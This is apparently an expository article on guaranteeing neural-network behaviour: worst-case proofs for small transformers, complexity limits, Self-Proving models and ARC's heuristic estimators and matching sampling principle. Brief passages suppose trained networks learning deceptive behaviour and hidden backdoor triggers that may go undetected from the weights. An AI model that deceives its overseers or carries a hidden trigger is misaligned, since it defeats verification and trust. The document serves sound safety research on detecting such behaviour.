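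### Checking that vectors are nearly at right angles

Some noise is a side effect of representing many features. A network can represent a feature of its input as a direction in its internal space, but when there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Each active feature then disturbs the others. The disturbance is usually small, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

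In a set of 100,000 random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the overlap between two vectors is typically about 0.03 in absolute value. The overlap is their dot product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Even the largest overlap among the five billion pairs would probably be only about 0.2. Proving that a particular set has no larger overlap takes a lot of computation, because the straightforward method calculates all five billion dot products. Gross told Filan that a substantially faster check for arbitrary vectors would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

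Finding the average overlap takes much less work than finding the largest. The sum of the squares of all the overlaps can be calculated from a 1,000×1,000 matrix, which takes about one-fiftieth as many multiplications to compute. However, that sum would be around ten million, and a pair of identical vectors would add only 2 to it. Even a very accurate average could therefore fail to reveal the one pair that matters to a worst-case proof.

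### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, places limits on any verification method. Suppose a network's inputs are bits, each 0 or 1. A ReLU network can calculate "a and b" as ReLU(a + b − 1) and "not a" as 1 − a, and these two operations are enough to build any logical formula. So for every formula there is a ReLU network of similar size that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false.

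If an output of 1 stands for a catastrophe, proving the network safe means proving that no combination of bits makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the classic NP-complete problem, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest formulas. Calculating the network's exact failure rate means counting all such combinations, which theorists believe is even harder.

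Proof length is a separate problem. A catastrophic input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, since anyone can run the network on it, but no single input can prove that a network is safe. Most complexity theorists believe that some logical formulas are never true but have no short proof of this, meaning one whose length is at most a fixed power of the formula's size. If so, some perfectly safe networks have no short proof of safety, however well anyone understands them.

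These results concern the hardest networks, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. The cubic proof for the max-of-four task is short because training produced a network that follows a simple rule. The results also apply only to methods that guarantee certainty, so they do not rule out sampling, which accepts a small chance of being wrong.

### Language models

Gross expected the crosscoder-based proofs to give vacuous bounds because of the same build-up of errors. A proof has to account for the error in the crosscoder's description from the first layer through all the later ones. Gross told Filan that he expected the accuracy of the bounds to fall off very quickly unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were data points. With that many features, the proof would have little advantage over running the model on all the data.

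Interactions between features add to the problem. If 100 features are active at once, a proof that considers them one at a time must treat the other 99 as errors, each as large as it is when its feature is the strongest. If these errors were equal in size and had random signs, their sum would typically be about ten times one error, but the proof must allow for them all having the same sign, which makes the sum 99 times one error.

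Checking the features in pairs gives a tighter bound, because it shows which feature is strongest at each point and how much the others disturb it. The work grows with the square of the number of features, and each pair takes about as much computation as running the model once. For 100,000 features, that would be billions of runs.

Gross's project therefore left out the step that carries errors through the layers. He said this step was about "the difference between worst case and random case" and considered it the same for every network.

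### Changing the network to make it provable

If the noise serves no purpose, training could remove it. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress it. The benefit could be large, because the noise in the attention scores is a product of four remainders. Halving all four would divide every bound in the table above by 16. The bound of 97, which takes little more than a pass over the weights to compute, would drop to about 6, less than one step in value. That would still be about 50 times the actual noise, but small enough for the proof to succeed.

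Fine-tuning can't remove noise that comes from useful features elsewhere in the network. To address this noise, Gross suggested replacing random arrangements with systematic ones whose overlaps are known in advance. One algebraic construction that could do this uses the formulas ax² + bx + c, where a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 30 and only the remainder after dividing by 31 is kept. There are 31³ = 29,791 such formulas. Each has a vector with 961 entries, one for every pair (x, y) of whole numbers from 0 to 30. An entry is 1/√31 if the formula turns x into y, and 0 otherwise.

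Two different formulas of this kind give the same value at no more than two choices of x, so the overlap between their vectors is at most 2/31, or about 0.065. To check a network that used these vectors, you could therefore read each vector once and confirm that it matches its formula, instead of making 444 million comparisons.

Gross presented this as a direction for research, without results showing that it would work in a language model. A model that learned its own directions may have benefited from placing related features close together, and a prescribed arrangement could remove that benefit. With either remedy, the guarantee applies only to the altered network, so developers would have to deploy that network and accept any loss of ability.

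Filan suggested calculating a random selection of entries in the noise table instead of all of them, which would leave the network as it is. Gross thought this was a good approach and was looking for someone to work on it. The only randomness would come from choosing which entries to check, so the method would need no assumption about the weights. But it would not rule out rare large entries. If 100 randomly chosen entries of a 64×64 table are all small, about 120 of the 4,096 could still be large. Gross also pointed out that different paths through a network share the same matrices, so someone would have to work out how to combine the estimates.

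### Models that prove each answer

Proofs can also cover a network's answers instead of its weights. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) propose "Self-Proving models", which give an answer and then prove to a separate verification algorithm that it is correct. They use an interactive proof, in which the verifier queries the model before accepting or rejecting the answer.

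Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple case that needs only one message. A model asked about 84 and 30 could answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. The verifier can check that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is true without knowing anything about the model. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the right-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

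The guarantee has two parts, with different quantifiers:

soundness: for every input and every model, the verifier rejects a wrong answer

success: for most inputs drawn from D, the trained model gives a right answer and the verifier accepts it

In interactive proofs, the verifier's questions can be random, and soundness then allows a very small chance of error. Soundness is still a worst-case guarantee, because it holds for any input and for a model built to deceive. The model's success rate, however, is an average over inputs and depends on training. Amit and colleagues analyse two training methods, one using records of exchanges that the verifier accepted and the other using reinforcement learning from the verifier's feedback.

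Noise in the weights doesn't weaken soundness, because the verifier never examines the weights. If the inputs in use differ from those in D, the model may more often fail to prove its answers, but the verifier still rejects wrong ones. The guarantee protects users from accepting a wrong answer but doesn't ensure that they get an answer. Each answer also needs its own proof, whereas a proof about the network would cover all its answers.

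Self-Proving models are limited mainly by their verifier, which is fixed and specified by hand, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) makes a similar point and instead studies proof systems that neural networks learn. A language model verifier would cover more kinds of question, but *Trust but Verify* (2026) cautions that the conditions for soundness do not automatically hold for one. The paper therefore makes no formal claim and tests whether questioning by a second model separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. The results were strong on chemistry and physics questions where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the answer.

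Soundness also covers only the claim the verifier checks. A few lines of arithmetic can detect any wrong greatest common divisor, but there is no comparable test for whether advice will cause harm.

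## Can performance be estimated from the weights without a proof?

A worst-case proof has to show that a network's small errors cancel, but someone who only wants a good estimate can assume this until they find a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians often reason this way. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible guess because no known pattern makes zero more or less common. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked how to make such reasoning as precise as proof.

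### The presumption of independence

The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The average of a product is harder, because it depends on how the factors are related. The presumption of independence supplies a default:

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y], unless there is a known reason for X and Y to be correlated.

For events that either happen or don't, this means multiplying their probabilities. For example, twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which supports the unproved conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes.

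Such an estimate can be slightly wrong by chance. It predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none or two would not be surprising. It can also be completely wrong because of an overlooked relationship. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The "probability 1" accounts for chance but not for the overlooked relationship. For twin primes, the known relationships raise the estimate by about 30%, and only a proof could rule out another relationship that would change the estimate completely.

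Christiano and colleagues sampled from a Wikipedia list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged for themselves which arguments were convincing. Number theory may also be a favourable case, because nobody selected the primes for a property. Training does select weights that make a network perform well, and good performance depends on the network's parts being related.

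### Three conditions, each one in a million

The presumption is most useful for rare events. In an example from ARC, a detector flags a network's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while sampling until a catastrophe occurs takes about 10¹⁸.

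These sample sizes give only a rough answer, because more than a third of the time, a million samples will include no example of a one-in-a-million event. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take a hundred times as many samples, but so would direct sampling, so the proportional saving is the same.

Testing the conditions separately takes far fewer samples, but it works only if they are independent, and a rare exception can make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a billion has an unusual feature that makes all three conditions hold. This changes each condition's probability by only about 0.1%, too little for the separate tests to detect. But the probability of a catastrophe is now about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The chance that three million samples include one of these inputs is about 0.3%. Samples therefore can't establish independence precisely enough,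 and the case for it has to come from the structure of the network and the inputs. In its example, ARC assumes that someone already understands this structure.

Correlations also arise in much smaller systems. Christiano and colleagues describe a circuit of logic gates with three random input bits. Its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Treating every gate's inputs as independent, each intermediate value is 1 with probability 3/8, so the output is 1 with probability

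(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%.

The true figure is 25%, because the two intermediate values share an input and tend to agree. Tracking their correlation would correct the error. A large network has too many correlations to track, so any method can track only some of them. Cumulant propagation, for example, keeps a limited set of summary statistics for each layer. A method also needs a default for the correlations it doesn't track, such as a guess about how three values behave together when only their pairwise correlations are known. Christiano and colleagues think that finding a coherent default is the main obstacle to formalising heuristic arguments.

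### What a heuristic estimator does

A heuristic estimator is a procedure G that takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π and returns a best guess at Y, written G(Y | Π). For a neural network, Y could be the expected score μ(θ), and Π could be a description of the network's structure. An argument might be a proof, a partial calculation or a relationship between two parts of the network.

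Like G, a proof checker takes a claim and an argument and does not search for arguments itself. It gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof, and one valid proof is enough to establish the claim. G returns a number even without any arguments, and each new argument can change that number. Because one argument can raise the number and another can lower it, G also needs a way to combine them.

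G(Y | Π) resembles a conditional expectation E[X | A], the average of X over the outcomes in which A happened. But Y has a single definite value, so there are no outcomes to average over. G's answer represents what someone should guess after doing only the calculations in Π.

ARC illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculations, each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true total, 78. Each calculation changes the estimate for only one digit, whereas sampling uses the digits already calculated to predict the others.

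A trained network is a harder case because G's starting guess is so poor. ARC's idea is that G, given no arguments, should estimate performance as if the network's weights were random, which in effect averages over random networks. Random networks perform badly, so an accurate estimate for a trained network depends on arguments that supply all the structure from training that matters for performance.

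### Which properties should an estimator have?

Christiano and colleagues propose six properties:

- **Constants:** if Y is just a number c, then G returns c.
- **Linearity:** G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- **Respect for proofs:** anyone who can prove that Y ≥ 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments G receives.
- **Irrelevant arguments:** adding one does not change the estimate.
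- **Order and repetition:** rearranging or repeating arguments does not change the estimate.
- **Presumption of independence:** if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π).

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

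Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. One simple candidate returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper limits. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) must equal 1, so the four estimates should add to 1. The midpoint rule gives each of them ½, for a total of 2, which violates linearity. A more sophisticated estimator for circuits tracks the correlations described in the arguments it is given, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1, which violates respect for proofs. By 2024, ARC still considered linearity and respect for proofs essential, but knew of estimators that have both properties and still behave unreasonably.

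The list leaves out the requirement that a new argument should never make the estimate worse, because no reasonable estimator could meet it. In the dig
example, the total is 78, but the first correct calculation moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5. Someone could also mislead G by choosing which calculations to reveal. The digits for √101 and √104 are 5 and 9, so revealing only these gives an estimate of 95. A proof checker can't be misled this way, because a valid proof remains valid whoever supplies it. A heuristic estimate is trustworthy only if the search for arguments was thorough and fair.

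### Errors that nobody can predict

If you can predict that your estimate will turn out too low, you should raise it now. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, try to turn this principle into a formal property that would narrow the search for G. In its simplest form, it is

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0.

The inner G estimates Y, so Y − G(Y | Π) is the error of that estimate. The outer G estimates this error from the same arguments. If the outer G returned 3, the original estimate should have been 3 higher.

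Probability theory has a similar rule, the law of iterated expectations, under which your expectation of your own future best guess equals your current best guess. The corresponding property for G is "iterated estimation":

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), where Π′ contains some of the arguments in Π.

After the calculation for √101, for instance, the estimate of the total is 90.5. The best guess at that point of the estimate after the next calculation should also be 90.5, although that estimate turns out to be 90. A related property, "error orthogonality", requires G to treat its error on Y as uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities. Otherwise, adding a multiple of one of those estimates would improve the estimate of Y.

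Both properties involve applying G to its own output, which causes two problems. First, a program could satisfy iterated estimation by calculating and returning G(Y | Π′) whenever it receives an expression of the form G(Y | Π), which would not improve its other estimates. Second, the properties are of little help in designing G, because even the simplest equation contains G's code, which the designer is trying to find.

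Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider "accuracy" properties, which replace the outer G with a real average over a distribution D of quantities:

E_Y[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0, with Y following D.

Here X is a predictor, a number that comes with each Y. If X is always 1, the equation requires the errors to average zero. For any other X, it requires that adding a multiple of X to the estimates would not improve them on average. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean zero, and the estimate is 3c₂. The errors average zero, but each error is 2c₁, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁.

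The accuracy properties avoid the nesting, but they need a distribution D, which again requires choosing what is typical. Even with D fixed, these properties caused difficulties on two test problems. Linear regression, the standard method for fitting a weighted sum of predictors, always gives an accurate estimate in principle, but it requires calculating the weights.

The first test problem is to find the average product of n normally distributed variables with mean zero from their covariances. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, and 20 variables can be paired in about 655 million ways. Some large parts of the sum can be calculated quickly, which makes them natural predictors of the total. Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating the regression weights for such partial sums is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the inputs that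 make a logical formula true. They conjecture that no other efficient method can combine the partial sums accurately.

The other test problem is the permanent of a matrix, which for a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Presuming independence in different ways leads to three estimates:

- half the product of the two row sums
- half the product of the two column sums
- one-eighth of the square of the sum of all the entries

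When the entries are independent normal variables, regression combines the estimates as 0.8 × (row + column) − 0.4 × total. For a matrix with a single 1 and three 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the total estimate is 1/8, so the result is −0.05, even though a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the total estimate gives 0, which is correct here. This formula never gives a negative answer for matrices without negative entries, but it is not accurate over any natural distribution. ARC knew of no natural way to get an estimate that was accurate and also never negative for such matrices. It gave up on accuracy as a formal version of the principle and later adopted the matching sampling principle instead.

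### A heuristic estimate for a small transformer

An estimator can be useful for a particular network even without a general definition of a good one. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) built an estimator for a transformer of the kind that Gross and colleagues studied. The network picks the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. Wu estimated its "soft accuracy", the average probability it assigns to the right answer.

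His method takes each possible largest number in turn and follows the calculation through the network:

1. For each possible last number, it works out how the attention scores of the largest number and of the other numbers are distributed. It stores each distribution as ten equally likely values.
2. It converts the scores into shares of attention, treating the scores at different positions as independent.
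3. It multiplies each share by the effect of copying that number to the output, again as if the two were independent, and adds up the results.
4. It converts the output scores into the probability of the right answer, then averages over all the possible largest numbers.

The independence assumptions are not quite true. In step 3, for example, both the share of attention and the copying effect depend on the same number. For the trained network, the errors mostly cancelled: the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990.

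ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* notes that Wu's argument roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds. The table compares the estimate with the bounds that Gross and colleagues proved for the task of finding the largest of ten numbers.

| Method | Result | Actual value | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic proof | At least 0.914 | 0.9988 | Certain |
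| Main sub-cubic proof | At least 0.674 | 0.9988 | Certain |
| Wu's heuristic estimate | 0.99992 | 0.99990 | None |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the proof figures are averages over 151 networks, with each answer scored as right or wrong and repeated numbers allowed. Still, the difference is large, mainly because Wu's estimate does not assume the worst case. The estimate took about three seconds on his computer. If the network's width grows along with its vocabulary, the computation grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size.

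An accurate estimate is less impressive for a network that is almost never wrong. Wu also ran a harder test on 100 versions of the network, each damaged by adding random noise to every weight. On average, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high, which is the unsafe direction. He measured the true values by running each version on 10,000 random inputs, which typically gives an error of at most half a point. Sampling was therefore more accurate than the heuristic estimate in this experiment. Storing more than ten values per distribution consistently lowered the estimates, so storing only ten may have caused some of the error.

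ARC also wants to use explanations to detect when a network does well for an unusual reason, which sampling can't do. G would receive only the arguments that explain the network's good performance on ordinary inputs, and would then estimate its performance on a new input. If G's estimate were low but the network did well, the usual explanation would not cover that input. Wu's method only estimates averages, and he left open how to apply it to a single input.

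### Counting surprises

An accurate estimate doesn't show that the explanation behind it is any good, since an explanation with enough adjustable details can fit almost anything. ARC proposes to measure the quality of explanations by "surprise accounting". The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The total for an explanation is

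total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences it relies on, and the remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once those coincidences are known. These are similar to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but the two surprises have the same unit, so they can be added.

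ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines them. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
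| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss and adds 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing it reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits, one for each pair that matches it, and raises the chance of TRUE only to about 78%, so by itself it reduces the total little, if at all. Noticing that the bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half adds seven more bits, but one half must then be TRUE, so the outputs add no further surprise.

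An explanation is complete when its total is no larger than the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. ARC built the bottom half by negating the top half and joined the two with an OR gate. This fixed exactly those 23 choices, so there is no reason to look for a better explanation.

Wu had not done this accounting for the max-of-ten network, but it could start roughly like this. With no explanation, each right answer is a 1-in-64 coincidence and adds 6 bits. There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences, so the total is about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits. One part of the explanation is that attention rises with a number's size. If every order of the 64 numbers were equally likely, getting the right order would add about 296 bits. The other part is that copying a number raises its own score the most, which is a 1-in-64 coincidence for each of the 64 numbers and adds 384 bits. Together, the two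 parts add about 680 bits.

Wu takes the limit to be roughly the number of weights, which is about 8,500 for this network. The two facts fit well within it, but the network's accuracy also depends on how steeply attention rises and how much the other terms interfere. Wu's method gets this information from tables it calculates from the weights, and these contain about 13,600 numbers, more than the network has weights. He strongly suspects that his argument exceeds the limit, in which case it partly restates the network instead of explaining it. One remedy he suggests is to predict the general distribution of the numbers, then count only departures from that prediction as surprises.

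### Proving the structure and treating the rest as random

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could deal with structureless noise by replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees for typical cases. Gross told Filan that one way to do this is to prove what you can about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or a default assumption of randomness for the rest. He stressed that this was his own reading of heuristic arguments and not ARC's.

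Such a hybrid could work for the attention noise in the max-of-four network. Treating that noise as random underestimates it by about 30%, but the error would be harmless here because a proof can establish that each step up in value gives a number a lead of more than three times the actual noise. A cautious user could require the lead to be several times the estimated noise, but no theorem determines how many times is enough.

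Shared matrices make it harder to combine such estimates across a whole network. In these transformers, the matrix that represents the input numbers affects the attention scores, the copying and the direct path to the output. Suppose a small random error a, with mean zero and typical size δ, enters two paths whose effects multiply. The product of the errors is a², which averages δ², whereas the product of two independent errors would average zero. Over 32 internal dimensions, the products of shared errors add up to about 32δ², while products of independent errors would typically add up to about 5.7δ² in size.

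Proofs don't have this problem because they can be combined without assuming independence, which was one of the reasons Gross gave for starting with them. For the hybrid, he asked whether to treat shared matrices as independent, sample separately for each path, or reuse the same samples. He thought even the simplest approach might work, but he had not worked out the details or what bounds it would give.

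## What would a formal average-case guarantee have to say?

Wu's estimate for the max-of-ten network was accurate, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. Anyone who checks a proof knows that its bound holds. A heuristic estimate needs a separate statement about how accurate the estimator is, and that statement has to specify:

- what the average error is an average over (inputs, networks, training runs or questions)
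- how large the average error can be
- how much computation the estimator can use
- what information the estimator receives besides the weights
- what stops that information from containing the answer

A statement that omits one of these can be true but useless. For example, if it doesn't limit computation, an estimator could satisfy it by running the network on every input.

The most developed attempt to state a formal average-case guarantee is ARC's matching sampling principle, whose limits on error and computation come from sampling. Hilton (2025) called the principle a "bold conjecture" in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work.

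### The first version

ARC starts with a version it knows is flawed. The network's input x is a string of n random bits, and the estimator G receives the weights θ, some advice π and a tolerance ε.

For every architecture there is an estimator G such that

for every θ there is advice π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that

for every ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, ε) takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times
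- (G(θ, π, ε) − μ(θ))² ≤ ε² · Var_x f(θ, x)
- G is mechanistic

A guarantee for random input bits can also cover realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, because the "network" can include a generator that turns the bits into those inputs.

Var_x f(θ, x) is the variance of the output across inputs. Averaging 1/ε² random outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times this variance, so G must match sampling's accuracy in about the same time. Suppose the output is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, which makes the variance 0.25. With ε = 0.01, G has time for about 10,000 runs of the network, and its error can be at most 0.005.

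In the order of the quantifiers, G comes before θ, so the estimator cannot be tailored to one network. The advice comes after θ, so it can be specific to the network, but it comes before ε, so the same advice has to work for both rough and precise estimates. Mikewins, a forum user affiliated with ARC, similarly argued that many simple trained networks might be no harder to estimate than random ones, but that a single algorithm for every trained network must be harder to find, because it would also have to handle untrained networks as a limiting case.

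ARC gives two reasons for limiting the length of the advice. It wants to learn the advice alongside the weights, so processing the advice should take about as long as processing the weights. It also argues that a network with far more structure than weights would be an "outrageous coincidence". The advice can take any format. Hilton described it as a string of bits that might encode, for instance, the singular value decomposition of a matrix. For trained networks, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests advice that specifies which complicated correlations the estimator should track.

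The argument for the principle is that any large departure from a default estimate has a cause, which can be given to G as advice. ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, when the default estimate is 50%. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference. The cause might be that parts of the circuit share inputs and are therefore correlated. Given this advice, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Alternatively, only ten of the bits might affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then only needs to identify the irrelevant bits, and G can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of the rest.

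The circuit with ten relevant bits also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If G can run only 512 of the 1,024 cases in the time allowed, it has to assume that half of the others give a 1. If those outputs are like coin tosses, G's typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples, so knowing the structure only halves the error.

### When the advice contains the answer

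The first version is flawed because the advice can contain μ(θ) and G can copy it. For a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 0 or 1, writing down the exact answer takes only about 100 bits. Copying it meets the limits on length, time and error for every ε. It doesn't matter how the answer was found. According to *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a beginner's guide to the principle, it could have come from a thousand years of computation or from an oracle.

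The requirement to be mechanistic might exclude copying, but only if someone could say exactly what it means. ARC instead makes the estimator answer a random question, fixed by a context c that forms part of the input, since an estimator that has the network's structure should be able to answer many questions about it. The order of the quantifiers and the limits on advice and running time stay the same, and G must still be mechanistic. G now also receives c, and the limit on its error becomes an average over questions:

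E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[f(θ, c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x f(θ, c, x)].

The advice cannot depend on c, so cheating would require a table with an answer for every context. If c has 100 bits, the table needs about 10³⁰ entries, far more than the number of weights in any network. If c has 10 bits, the table needs only 1,024 entries, which could easily fit. Cheating is also possible if the network ignores c, because every question then has the same answer. The repair works only when there are a great many questions and their answers differ substantially.

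ARC does not ask for accuracy on every context, because a context can be as complicated as a network. For example, c could be a program that the network runs on x. G would then have to estimate the average output of any such program, however difficult, without any advice about it. Averaging over c avoids this requirement but allows large errors on rare contexts. The error on a context that comes up one time in a million can be up to a thousand times the permitted root-mean-square error.

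### What the repaired version leaves open

The repaired version is an average-case statement that does not mention training. It averages over questions but still covers every possible θ, including weights chosen by an adversary, so it doesn't define a typical network. The advice has to account for whatever is unusual about the weights.

The principle claims only that suitable advice exists. Hilton's example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a network behaves. There may be no efficient way to tell from the weights whether a network has one, so the advice would have to reveal it. Someone who has only the weights gets no guarantee until they find the advice. ARC acknowledges that this makes the statement "not very useful" on its face, and it has a separate version, tied to a training algorithm, that limits how hard the advice can be to find.

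The error limit also requires very little for rare events. Guessing zero is more accurate than sampling when failures are rare enough, so an estimator with a budget of a billion runs could meet the limit by returning zero whenever the failure rate is below one in a billion. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling for all weights would do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. That hope is ARC's main reason for pursuing the principle, but it is not part of the principle.

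### What does "mechanistic" mean?

Sampling already meets the limits on time and error, so the principle is bold because it requires the estimator to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, whereas sampling generalises from examples.

In ARC's illustration, a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output. G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and every output is 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but G, as a mechanistic estimator, should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20. It counts the 100 ones and keeps the default of 0 for every other input, because it has no structural reason to treat those inputs like the tested ones. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation for this, but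 G cannot return 1 without that explanation.

This seems perverse if the 100 inputs were random, because a network that outputs 1 for less than 95% of inputs has less than a 0.6% chance of producing 100 ones in a row, whatever its structure. The mechanistic estimator leaves out this good evidence. ARC accepts this because it wants estimates based on reasons, which could cover events too rare to appear in any sample.

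ARC also gives an example from number theory. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so it scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone factorises 10,000 of them and the scores add up to 200. Sampling gives an estimate of 200 / 10,000 = 0.02. A mechanistic estimator can use the same factorisations with the presumption that scores average zero and are unrelated to each other. It then divides 200 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.0000002.

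The mechanistic estimate is probably much closer. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 in size, so the estimate of 0.02 is almost entirely sampling noise. But mathematicians have not proved that the scores are unrelated, and an unknown pattern could make the mechanistic estimate badly wrong. ARC argues that such a pattern would have an explanation, which someone could supply as advice.

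The estimator can choose at random which numbers to factorise, but it can't treat the results as representative. Under ARC's working definition, it must never assume that any object's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. This includes parts of the network and anything calculated from it. The estimator can't conclude from 100 samples that two neurons are correlated, even if it draws the samples from its own mechanistic model of an earlier layer.

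This rule is hard to define formally. Banning randomness isn't enough, because the advice could contain a fixed list of test inputs. Random lists meet the error limit on average, so at least one list must meet it. If that list fits in the advice, G can run the network on it without randomness.

Requiring deduction isn't enough either. Someone could start from the default that a network has the same unknown probability of outputting 1 on every input, and that all values of this probability are equally likely. After the network outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs, Bayes' theorem gives an estimate of 101/102, or about 0.99, and every step is a deduction. ARC's rule excludes this default because the default already assumes that tested inputs are a guide to untested ones. A formal definition would therefore have to specify which defaults are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues had already said that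 the main obstacle to formalising heuristic arguments was finding a coherent default.

Researchers at ARC seem to agree in practice on what counts. Hilton said that very few edge cases remained, although the notion was not yet precise enough for anyone else to check. Their agreement is enough to guide research, but nobody can prove or refute the whole principle while its central term is undefined.

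The rule applies to the network, not to the source of its inputs. No one can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so an estimator has to learn this from data. ARC treats the network and the data differently because training has optimised the weights to produce behaviour that looks good, and possibly behaviour that deceives, whereas the data hasn't been optimised this way unless someone has tampered with it. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown centre, an estimator can use samples to locate the centre, then calculate the network's average output for that curve mechanistically.

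Judging estimators only by accuracy and compute would not ensure that they are mechanistic. In 2026, ARC ran a contest in estimating the outputs of MLPs. Any method was allowed, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one contestant's write-up, describes putting most of the effort into an analytic method that turned out to be "the wrong branch". The contestant's final entry used an improved form of sampling and beat the contest's Monte Carlo reference by a factor of 2.2 at equal compute. One entry is weak evidence about the best possible algorithm, but it shows that a competitive estimator need not be mechanistic.

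### Does the advice have to be checkable?

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' proofs about permutation networks also used advice, but their bounds hold for every π, so bad advice can only make a bound looser. The matching sampling principle requires only that some π works. Given a different π, G could return any number, with no sign of an error.

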